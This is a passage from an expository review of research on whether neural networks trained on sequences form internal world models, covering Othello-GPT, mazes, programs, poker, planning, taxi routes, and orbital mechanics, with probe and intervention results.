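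When the researchers switched a connection on or off at every semicolon, the path changed to suit the altered maze, although adding connections worked better than removing them. The paths stayed coherent even when the researchers added more connections than any training maze contained. But the networks failed when the same mazes were described in the input, which made the text longer than in training. The part of the network that finds a path could therefore handle more connections than the part that reads the description.

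### Programs

For a computer program, the hidden state is what the program has done so far. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program followed several examples of a starting grid and the grid the program should produce from it. The text never included the intermediate grids produced after each instruction, but a probe could read them from the network's activations, and did so more accurately as training went on.

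As with Othello, the network might store only the instructions, and the probe might learn to execute them. Comparing it with an untrained network doesn't rule this out, because training could make the stored instructions easier for the probe to read.

Jin and Rinard's control changes what the instructions mean. Suppose the robot starts at the bottom-left corner, facing east, and the program is "move, turn left, move". It ends one square east and one square north of the corner, facing north. If "move" and "turn left" swap meanings, the same program turns the robot north, moves it one square and turns it west, so it ends one square north of the corner, facing west.

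The experimenters recompute all the intermediate grids under the new meanings and train new probes to predict them from the same activations. The new probes should do about as well as the old ones if the network stores only the instructions, since the new meanings are equally simple to learn, but worse if the network has already computed the instructions' effects under the original meanings. The new probes did worse, which indicates that the network does at least some of the interpretation.

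Unlike the Othello edits, this control changes the meaning of the language and leaves the activations as they are, so it can't show whether the network uses the intermediate grids to write the next instruction.

### When the text does not fix the state

In all these tasks, a perfect observer could work out the state from the input, but in many others the input only makes some states more likely than others. The simplest formal version is a hidden Markov model, a process whose unseen state changes at random from step to step and determines the probability of each visible symbol.

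Take two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly, but after each toss has a 10% chance of switching to the other coin. An observer sees only the results. If b is the observer's probability that the next toss uses coin A, then after a head the probability that it was coin A is

p = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

and, allowing for a switch, the new b is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Tails work the same way with 0.8 and 0.2 exchanged. Starting from b = 0.5, this gives:

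| Tosses so far | Probability that the next coin is A | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Heads, tails | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Tails, heads | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The single number b contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. A count of heads would leave out the order of the tosses, which matters because "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" lead to different predictions. A probability distribution over hidden states, like the one b describes, is called a belief state, though "belief" here means only a set of probabilities. A network that predicts the tosses as well as possible has to carry equivalent information, even though its input never includes the name of a coin.

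Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and looked for probability distributions over the hidden states, given the sequence so far. With three hidden states, each distribution is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. The points for different histories can form an intricate pattern. A linear map from the residual stream reproduced this pattern, so the transformers represented how likely each state was, not just which was most likely.

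Poker poses the same problem on a much larger scale, because each player's cards are hidden from the others. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The transformer learned to fill in tokens removed from the records of more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em.

They first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer about 98%. This isn't strong evidence of a world model, because the rank follows from cards that appear in the text and probes could already read it at the earliest layer. The probe with a hidden layer may have worked out much of the answer itself from a record of the cards.

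The other target was equity, an estimate of the player's chance of winning, which depends on cards the player can't see. For this test the researchers hid everyone else's private cards. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with equity estimates from simulated games, so R² is at most 0.35. Some information about winning chances is present, but equity is a single number, and many distributions over the opponents' cards could produce the same value.

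Kamel and colleagues also argue mathematically that beliefs should be easy to read. In the coin example, the probability of heads is 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b), a weighted sum of the two probabilities in the belief state, and the same holds for any future event in any such process. This proves that correct predictions are linear in the beliefs, but not that a network stores the beliefs linearly, and the equity result came from a nonlinear probe. The study reports no edits.

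### Planning with a pretrained model

The networks described so far were small, and most learned a single task. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, further trained Gemma 2, a general-purpose language model with 9 billion weights, on plans. Their two tasks were Blocksworld, in which an arm moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack, and Logistics, which involves flying packages between locations.

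A state in these tasks is a list of statements that are true or false, such as "the arm is empty" or "block 1 is on block 2". Each action has conditions. For example, the arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The model received the starting state, the goal and a sequence of valid actions, but not the states in between in the basic version of the experiment.

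Linear probes could distinguish valid from invalid next actions almost perfectly, but they had mixed success with the state itself. They could read whether the arm was empty, but not reliably which block was on which. In Logistics they did worst on the locations of packages. The statements they read well tended to involve only one object that varied. Emami and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect how the probes learned, because "the arm is empty" is true about half the time, while any particular pair of blocks is rarely stacked. Still, a Blocksworld state consists mostly of which block is on which, and the models solved nearly all problems of the size they had trained on. The models may have looked up the stacking in the earlier text when they needed it instead of storing it where the probes were reading.

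The researchers also checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. The result depended heavily on the training plans, as the figures for Blocksworld show:

| Plans used for training | Ranks all valid actions above invalid ones | Reaches the goal with 3–5 blocks | Reaches the goal with 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 80% | 97% | 0% |
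| Random actions, never returning to an earlier state | 36% | 99% | 53% |
| Efficient plans from a planning program | 9% | 100% | 59% |

The models trained on random actions did best on this measure of which actions were allowed, but they reached no goals once there was a sixth block. The models trained on efficient plans gave almost no probability to valid actions other than their next choice, although a probe could identify those actions as valid from the models' activations. None of the models needed to represent the rules in full to do well on familiar problems. The probes for valid actions still worked on problems with six to ten blocks, even where planning had failed. Emami and colleagues did not edit the activations, and say it is unclear whether the models use these representations to plan.

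### Where the evidence is causal

The chess and maze networks support the same kind of conclusion as Othello-GPT, because when researchers changed part of the represented state, the output shifted towards what the new state allowed. The Leela experiments also provide causal evidence, but they mostly disrupted information about a future move. They did not replace one planned move with another and check that the network followed the new plan.

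For programs, hidden Markov models, poker and planning, the evidence described here comes from reading information out of the model's internal activations. These include the cases most like ordinary uses of a language model, where the text leaves out facts or where a large model has already learned from general writing.

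## Does the network compute from a board or from many local rules?

Editing Othello-GPT's record of the board changes the moves it predicts, so the network uses that record. The edits don't show how the network worked out the board. The network can't replay a long game move by move, because each layer can only use what the previous layer computed for earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is complete at the sixth layer, only the seventh and eighth layers can use it to work out the board after move 21.

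In 2024, a group of student researchers proposed that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics" instead. They conjectured that it computes who owns each disc by combining many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than following a short general procedure. Mitchell describes their report in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*.

### How local rules add up to a board

The rules are in the network's MLPs. Each MLP in Othello-GPT computes 2,048 intermediate numbers, called neurons. Every neuron has its own fixed vector v, and the MLP adds these vectors to the residual stream in proportion to the neurons' values a:

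MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₀₄₈v₂₀₄₈

If w is a probe's direction for "C4 is yours", neuron n adds aₙ(w·vₙ) to the probe's score for that label. The sign of this term determines whether the neuron counts for or against the label.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, give an example from the student researchers' work, a neuron in the second layer that follows this rule:

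*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".*

The rule doesn't need to check whether D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four squares that start full. "Yours" means the discs of whoever just played A4, since it is now the other player's turn. If White played A4, the rule marks all three discs as white. Whether this is right depends on the row before the move:

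| B4, C4, D4 before White plays A4 | After the move | Where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black, black, white | White, white, white | Nowhere |
| Black, white, black | White, white, black | D4 |
| White, black, white | No change | C4 |
| White, black, black | No change | C4 and D4 |
| Black, black, black, with no white disc to close the line | No change | All three |

In the last three cases, White must have trapped discs along another line. The rule is still useful because a disc placed on A4, at the edge of the board, can trap others in only five directions.

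Other neurons can correct the errors. In the fourth case, suppose, with made-up numbers, that the A4 neuron moves the balance on C4 by 2 towards "yours", and two neurons that respond to earlier moves on C4 each move it by 1.5 towards "mine". The total is 1 towards "mine", which is correct. Mitchell reports that individual rules can be wrong and can contradict one another, but that together they almost always give the right result.

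Later neurons similarly respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as "C3 is empty, D4 is yours and E5 is mine", where a disc on C3 would trap D4. Every legal move in Othello matches at least one pattern of this kind, in which an empty square is followed in a line by one or more of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. On an 8-by-8 board there are 17 such patterns for C3 and 960 for all 60 playable squares. A complete list of them would specify exactly which moves are legal. The rules that turn a board into moves can therefore be numerous and local but still exact, unlike the A4 rule, which is sometimes wrong.

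A program that replayed the game would never choose an illegal move, but Othello-GPT occasionally does. Cao and colleagues report a 7.1% probability of at least one illegal move by move 58. Their appendix shows that this probability is cumulative, so a constant risk of about 0.13% per move would produce the same figure. Its rise during the game therefore doesn't show that late positions are harder for the network. Nanda and colleagues provide better evidence that the network's method changes during the game. They found that late in a game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board.

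### How much of the network do the rules describe?

The A4 neuron could be an isolated case, so Singh and colleagues looked for rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, in this case of the neuron's value. The questions could be about the contents of any square, the last move, or which discs that move turned over. They limited each tree to four questions in a row.

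In the sixth layer, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%, with an R² above 0.7. The method worked best in the sixth and seventh layers, where earlier research had located the choice of legal moves. The remaining neurons may follow longer rules, represent continuous quantities, or work only in groups. Singh and colleagues also cite research on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Their trees cannot describe these circuits.

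The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the well-described neurons were replaced with the output of their trees. Removing the same neurons sharply reduced performance, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

A finer test checked whether each neuron does the particular job its tree describes. For every playable square, Singh and colleagues chose two line patterns that make a move there legal. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions where the move was legal through that pattern with positions where it was legal through the other:

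| Effect on the square's probability | Legal through the targeted pattern | Legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| Average fall, 48 outer squares | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |
| Falls below 10% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |

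The neurons matter more for their own patterns. The abstract describes the effect as about 5 to 10 times stronger, but that holds only for some measures, and the average fall in probability was about twice as large. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases, so the network must have other ways to recognise that it is legal.

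Almost all the conditions in the decision trees concern the board. The trees worked about as well when Singh and colleagues replaced the true board with the one that probes decoded from the network's activations. Many of the local rules in the later layers therefore appear to operate on a board that the network has already represented.

The network also seems to have only one linear copy of this board. After the sixth layer, a probe read the squares with 99.4% accuracy. Singh and colleagues then removed the directions that probe used and trained a new one, which reached only 33%, no better than random guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but not a copy in some other form.

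### Arithmetic in general language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also seem to use local rules, at least for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four such models, the largest with 70 billion weights, on problems like "226 − 68 =". Their main example was Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3, in which every number up to 1,000 is a single token.

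A few attention heads in this model copy the two numbers and the sign to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough for this. One of them is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raised those of numbers from 140 to 160, only 158 would be raised by all three, so no single neuron has to identify the answer.

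Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved some of the covered problems because several types of rule contribute to each answer.

The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the mistakes. But the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker on the wrong ones. In Pythia, another of the models, the rules developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

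Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but that no set of them is likely to cover every possible sum. Their result may also depend on how the models split up numbers. A model that receives one digit at a time could more easily learn the column-by-column method that children use. The study is less informative about world models, because the probes tested for the final answer rather than an intermediate state, such as the digit carried from one column to the next.

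### Why training would produce an uneven board

Next-token training rewards Othello-GPT for predicting the next legal moves, which often don't depend on the colour of every disc. For example, if a disc has empty squares on both sides in a row, nobody can trap it along that row on the next move, whatever its colour. The colour may matter later, once one of those squares fills up, but it isn't obvious why the network would keep track of it in the meantime.

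Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, answer this by dividing up the gradient, the signal that determines how training adjusts the weights. For any activation in the network, they show that

gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

Take the activation at one layer after move 20:

- The direct part comes from the prediction of move 21 and passes through this activation.
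- The pre-cached part also passes through this activation, but comes from predictions of later moves, because later positions can read the activation through attention.
- The shared part doesn't pass through this activation. It still affects it, because the network uses the same weights at every position.

The direct part does not favour representing a disc whose colour is irrelevant to the next move. The other two parts can, because the colour may matter later in the same game or at other positions where the network uses the same weights.

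Rofin and colleagues tested this on a six-layer Othello network. They called a disc "useful" if changing its colour would change the set of legal next moves, and "useless" otherwise. After training the network and fitting probes to it, they repeated exactly the same training run. At each step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the probes' readings towards their values in the finished network. A positive total means that this part of the gradient helped to form the representation. The 95% confidence intervals were:

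| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helped with useful discs but had no clear effect on useless ones, which the network learned mostly through the shared part. The combined effect was larger for useful discs than for useless ones, and their intervals don't overlap. As expected from this difference, probes were more accurate on useful discs at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

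In a separate experiment, Rofin and colleagues blocked the pre-cached part throughout training. The network then predicted moves less well, and probes read its board much less accurately. Pre-caching therefore seems to matter more than one would expect from its small totals in the table. Some computations need one layer to prepare information that a later position will use, and without the pre-cached part, training does not directly reward that preparation.

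The intervals cover only 16 central squares and come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the result would vary from one network to another. The deficit must be fairly small in the full-size Othello-GPT, since linear probes classify 99.6% of its squares correctly. Still, the experiment gives a reason why a network might be less reliable at distinguishing two boards that allow the same next moves.

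### Can local rules make up a world model?

Critics take the heuristics as evidence against a world model. Mitchell compares them to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions, and contrasts them with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She accepts that the network uses its record of the board, but thinks a proper model should also be compact and adaptable. If the network has only a large collection of special cases for an 8-by-8 board, they would help it little when the board changed.

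Supporters can reply that every computation consists of local steps. A chip can add two numbers even though each of its logic gates handles only a few binary digits. Similarly, the A4 neuron doesn't show that Othello-GPT has no board, because the neuron helps fill one in. Li and colleagues compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which some layers gradually write a world model while others are already using it.

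The edits support this reply. If the rules went straight from the list of moves to a prediction, editing the board would not change the predictions, because the list stays the same. The predictions do change, as they would if the rules used the board. Lee and colleagues also found that the directions for different squares share some structure, which would be surprising if the board were 64 unrelated records.

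So a network can have both local rules and a world model, if "world model" means a representation of the current state that the network uses. But the comparison with an adding chip only partly supports the case for a world model. The chip repeats the same few gates for each digit, and they work for every input, while the A4 rule applies to one move on one edge of the board and is sometimes wrong. If Othello-GPT had to learn a separate set of rules for H4, the matching square on the opposite edge, it has learned to fill in the board without learning a general rule for how discs turn over. That would count against a world model in the stronger senses, which require a model of how states change and what would happen under different conditions.

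Mitchell gives a 10-by-10 board as an example of a harder test, but Othello-GPT has no tokens for the 36 extra squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues withheld a quarter of all games from training. That doesn't show whether the network computes from a board or from many local rules either, because the remaining games would still have contained nearly all the same local patterns.

The network's mistakes would be more informative. When Othello-GPT picks an illegal move, a probe can read the board the network represents at that point. If the network chose the move from that board, the board should usually contain an error that would make the move legal. If the board is correct, the move probably came from rules that bypass it.

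The other experiment would test whether the rules are general. An experimenter could train a new network on games in which a disc on A4 never traps others along the row, but discs on H4 and in other rows do. The experimenter would then give the network a game that includes the missing kind of move and use a probe to read B4 and C4. If the network had learned how trapping works in general, the probe should show that those discs have been turned over. If it had learned a separate rule for each place, the probe should show the wrong colors there but the right ones after the same kind of move elsewhere on the board.

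## Does the learned model hold up when the route, the opening or the task changes?

Othello-GPT almost never ranks an illegal move first, but legal predictions are weaker evidence of an internal board than they seem. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a seven-column grid until it is full. Four in a row doesn't end the game, so the only illegal move is to play in a full column. The state of the game is the number of discs in each column.

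A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the grid. But if each column can hold 1,000 discs, its predictions are legal in more than 99% of states, because most states have no full column.

The usual test misses this because it checks only the next move. Suppose column 1 has room for three more discs in one grid and five in another, and the grids are otherwise the same. Both allow the same next moves. The difference appears only after three more discs go into column 1, when a fourth is legal only in the second grid. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows that some sequence of moves like this separates any two states that differ in a way that affects which later moves are legal, though the sequence may be long.

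### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Their method uses only the network's output probabilities and works for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

The *sequence compression* test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The experimenters use the network to generate continuations of one history, then check whether it also allows those continuations after the other.

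The *sequence distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after the first and illegal after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network allows after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of all continuations the network treats this way that are in fact legal after the first history and illegal after the second.

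The Connect-4 predictor allows every move after every history, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is zero. A network that treated every history as a separate state could have high distinction recall but a poor compression score, so both tests are necessary.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned records of taxi rides into lists of directions. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street between them. Each list starts with a pickup point and a destination, followed by compass directions such as "north" and "east". The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

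The researchers built three training sets from the same map. The first contained the shortest route for each ride. The second contained routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, to imitate traffic. The third contained random routes. They trained transformers on each set and kept the best one for each. The model kept for the shortest routes had 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

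All three networks gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new trips, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. They did much worse on the new tests:

| Training routes | Number of routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
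| Random | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could almost always read the taxi's location from the random-route network's activations, and the network almost always distinguished between different states. But for half of the states, its predictions depended on how the taxi had got there. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the network's compression score was 100%, so the differences in its predictions appeared further along the route.

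The compression test is strict, however, so a score of 0.50 does not mean that the network was wrong half the time. For each pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations and counted the pair as a failure if any of them contained a single disallowed turn. If the 30 continuations contained 1,000 turns in total and disallowed turns occurred independently, a rate of one in about 1,400 turns would fail half the pairs.

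The distinction scores of the other two networks are also hard to interpret. Training on shortest routes rewards a network for giving almost no probability to a legal but roundabout turn, just as the Blocksworld planners trained on efficient plans gave almost none to valid but unnecessary actions. The test counts this low probability as a failure to recognise a legal turn.

### The map and the detours

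To see whether the errors mattered, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that the random-route network's directions implied. Their algorithm followed 6,400 generated routes and used real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that does not exist, the algorithm added the street that let it follow as many of the remaining directions as possible. The map contained streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have to pass over other streets.

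About a fifth of the routes in this exercise were invalid, because the researchers chose pickup points and destinations differently from the training data. Any set of routes with that many errors would produce some false streets. For comparison, the researchers randomly mislabelled turns in correct routes until the same share was invalid. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors in otherwise correct routes. The network's map is a way of visualising its output, though, and nobody found it inside the network.

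The detour test is closer to a practical problem. As a network produced a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows how often the network still completed a valid route:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
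| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so after a detour the first network had to continue a kind of route that was absent from its training data. A driver with a map would plan again from the new intersection. The random-route network was trained on wandering routes and did far better after detours, though its success rate fell to 51% when the researchers replaced 75% of turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

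### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on games between human players. Here a detour replaces the network's move with a random legal one:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, 1% detours | Legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
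| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |

The second network depended on the kinds of position that good players reach. Championship players avoid bad moves, so the network might give a legal but bad move less than 1% probability, which would lower its distinction recall. But this can't explain the detour results, which count only illegal moves.

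Human play may not be the only reason the championship network did worse, since it also had far fewer games to learn from. Random games cover many more positions and give every legal move equal weight, so training on them favors tracking the whole board. Of the networks in these experiments, the one trained on random Othello games comes closest to having a coherent model of its domain.

The researchers tried a similar test on general-purpose language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. They gave a model two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible, then asked whether further statements were consistent with each set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score was only 0.21. The best score was 0.53, for a version of Qwen 1.5. According to the paper's text, no model exceeded 40%, but its table contradicts this. One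 inconsistent answer about five statements was enough to fail, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Learning from a few labels

A network can be consistent at its own task and still be unable to use what it learned for anything else. Vafa and colleagues tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using the arbitrary-label procedure described earlier. For each of 100 random labellings, they fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.

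With so few examples, many ways of labelling the remaining sequences fit the data. The way a learner tends to choose is its inductive bias. The researchers measure it with two quantities, the inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and towards distinguishing state (D-IB):

R-IB = probability that x and x′ get the same prediction, if φ(x) = φ(x′)
D-IB = probability that x and x′ get different predictions, if φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

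For example, suppose sequences a and b lead to one board, and c and d lead to another. After four rounds of fine-tuning, the network makes these predictions:

| Round | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two pairs with the same board, (a, b) and (c, d), give eight comparisons over four rounds. The predictions match in six, so R-IB is 0.75. The four pairs with different boards give 16 comparisons, and the predictions differ in eight, so D-IB is 0.5. We should expect no more than that, because two boards with random labels get different labels only half the time. It is therefore not an error that round 2 gives both boards the same prediction, but rounds 3 and 4 are wrong because each gives different predictions for the same board. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

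Two Othello openings that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by tracking which moves had occurred. The researchers therefore used 210 openings that all contained the same ten moves, along with the shorter sequences at the start of each.

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 on R-IB, which measures whether a model treats equivalent openings alike, and 0.62 on D-IB, which measures whether it tells different boards apart. The same architecture with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same labels, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello therefore left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB. The four other kinds of network in the study improved on R-IB, one of them from 0.23 to 0.63, but their D-IB fell somewhat.

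Training on Othello still helped with some other tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It also did better on questions about how the discs were distributed. Unlike the arbitrary labels, which depend only on whether two boards are identical, these questions depend on what is on the board. A network could represent individual squares well enough to count discs without treating each complete board as a unit.

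### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. When fine-tuned to write out the board, the networks often produced one that contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. The researchers then split the D-IB comparisons by whether the two different boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All the other architectures also scored lower when the legal moves were the same.

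This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that training does less to make a network represent discs that don't affect the next move. But if the networks kept only the set of legal moves, they would have failed the earlier distinction test, which looked at longer continuations, and probes could not have recovered nearly every square of Othello-GPT's board. A score of 0.46 is also well above zero. Information about the rest of the board is probably present, but has less influence when the network has to generalise from a few labels.

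### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated solar systems to test whether it would learn Newton's law of gravity or only predict orbits, as Kepler did. The training data contained 10 million sequences of planets' positions at regular intervals, totaling 20 billion tokens. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. On new solar systems, the transformer predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999.

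Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was close to Newton's. One was

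F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and another was

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

For comparison, the same search recovered Newton's law every time when it used forces from a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Symbolic regression returns some formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule. The five strange formulas for gravity therefore mainly show that the transformer's predictions had no consistent relation to mass and distance, and probably not that it contained five laws of gravity.

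The comparison was also somewhat unfair because the simple predictor was given the planet's mass. The force depends on that mass, but a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about it. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements should reveal both masses. The formula was still wrong, with the force falling off as 1/exp(r) instead of 1/r².

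In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions at 450 times. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The prompt included the force at ten of those times but called it only an "outcome". The models had to predict it at the other 440, and most of their predictions were poor. This tests whether a model recognises an unnamed quantity as a force, which is a narrower question than whether it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game.

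### A network that represents force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa and colleagues' design made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to learn, partly because of its 7,000 bins. Neighbouring positions can fall into different bins, and before training their tokens are no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the transformer has to learn which positions are close together.

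The network that Vafa and colleagues released had learned the bins' positions only roughly. A linear probe recovered a bin's position from its token's vector with an R² of 0.86, and in the recovered positions a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Such inaccurate positions would make it hard for the network to compute distance, and therefore force, although later layers might correct some of the distortion.

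Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on a simpler task, predicting points on a wave, and found that the error in the map followed a regular pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^1.33

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for this. Fewer bins give a better map, but with too few the predictions become imprecise.

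The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up as the network feeds its predictions back into itself, until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. During training, they added random noise to the earlier positions but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the networks that used bins, whatever the amount of data.

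Even then, the transformer did not represent force precisely. The last change was to limit how many past positions it could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The two most recent positions supply everything except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that receives only these two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration. A network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes found this difference:

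| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Window lengths in between gave intermediate results. The longer windows also produced more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

These results show that a transformer can learn to represent force from positions alone. They only partly answer Vafa and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues used probes and did not repeat the transfer test. Liu and colleagues also gave the star the same mass in every system, while Vafa and colleagues varied it. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but it takes at least three to show how strongly an unfamiliar star attracts it, so a window of two would not be enough in the original problem.

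### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to test?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it may overwrite the knowledge the experiment is supposed to find. They repeated the orbit study and tried to predict the force in 50 solar systems unlike those in training. Predictions from a linear probe on the unchanged network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The correlation was 0.05 after they fine-tuned the whole network, 0.65 after they fine-tuned only the last layer, and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions.

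The deeper layers had changed most. In the neurons that changed most, speed and distance from the star had become harder to read, while mass had not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. With so little variety, the network could fit its examples without the quantities it would need elsewhere.

This weakens the conclusion that the original network contained nothing like Newtonian force, but the probe had limited success. Its predictions were off by 24.5% on average, and the formula fitted to them had a leftover term in distance and mass as well as a 1/r² term. In Newton's law, the masses multiply 1/r².

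The two studies also measure different things. A probe tests whether force is easy to read from the network, while fine-tuning tests whether the network uses it when learning something new from a few examples. If ordinary fine-tuning loses the information, that is a weakness for anyone who wants to adapt the network, even if the information was there at the start.

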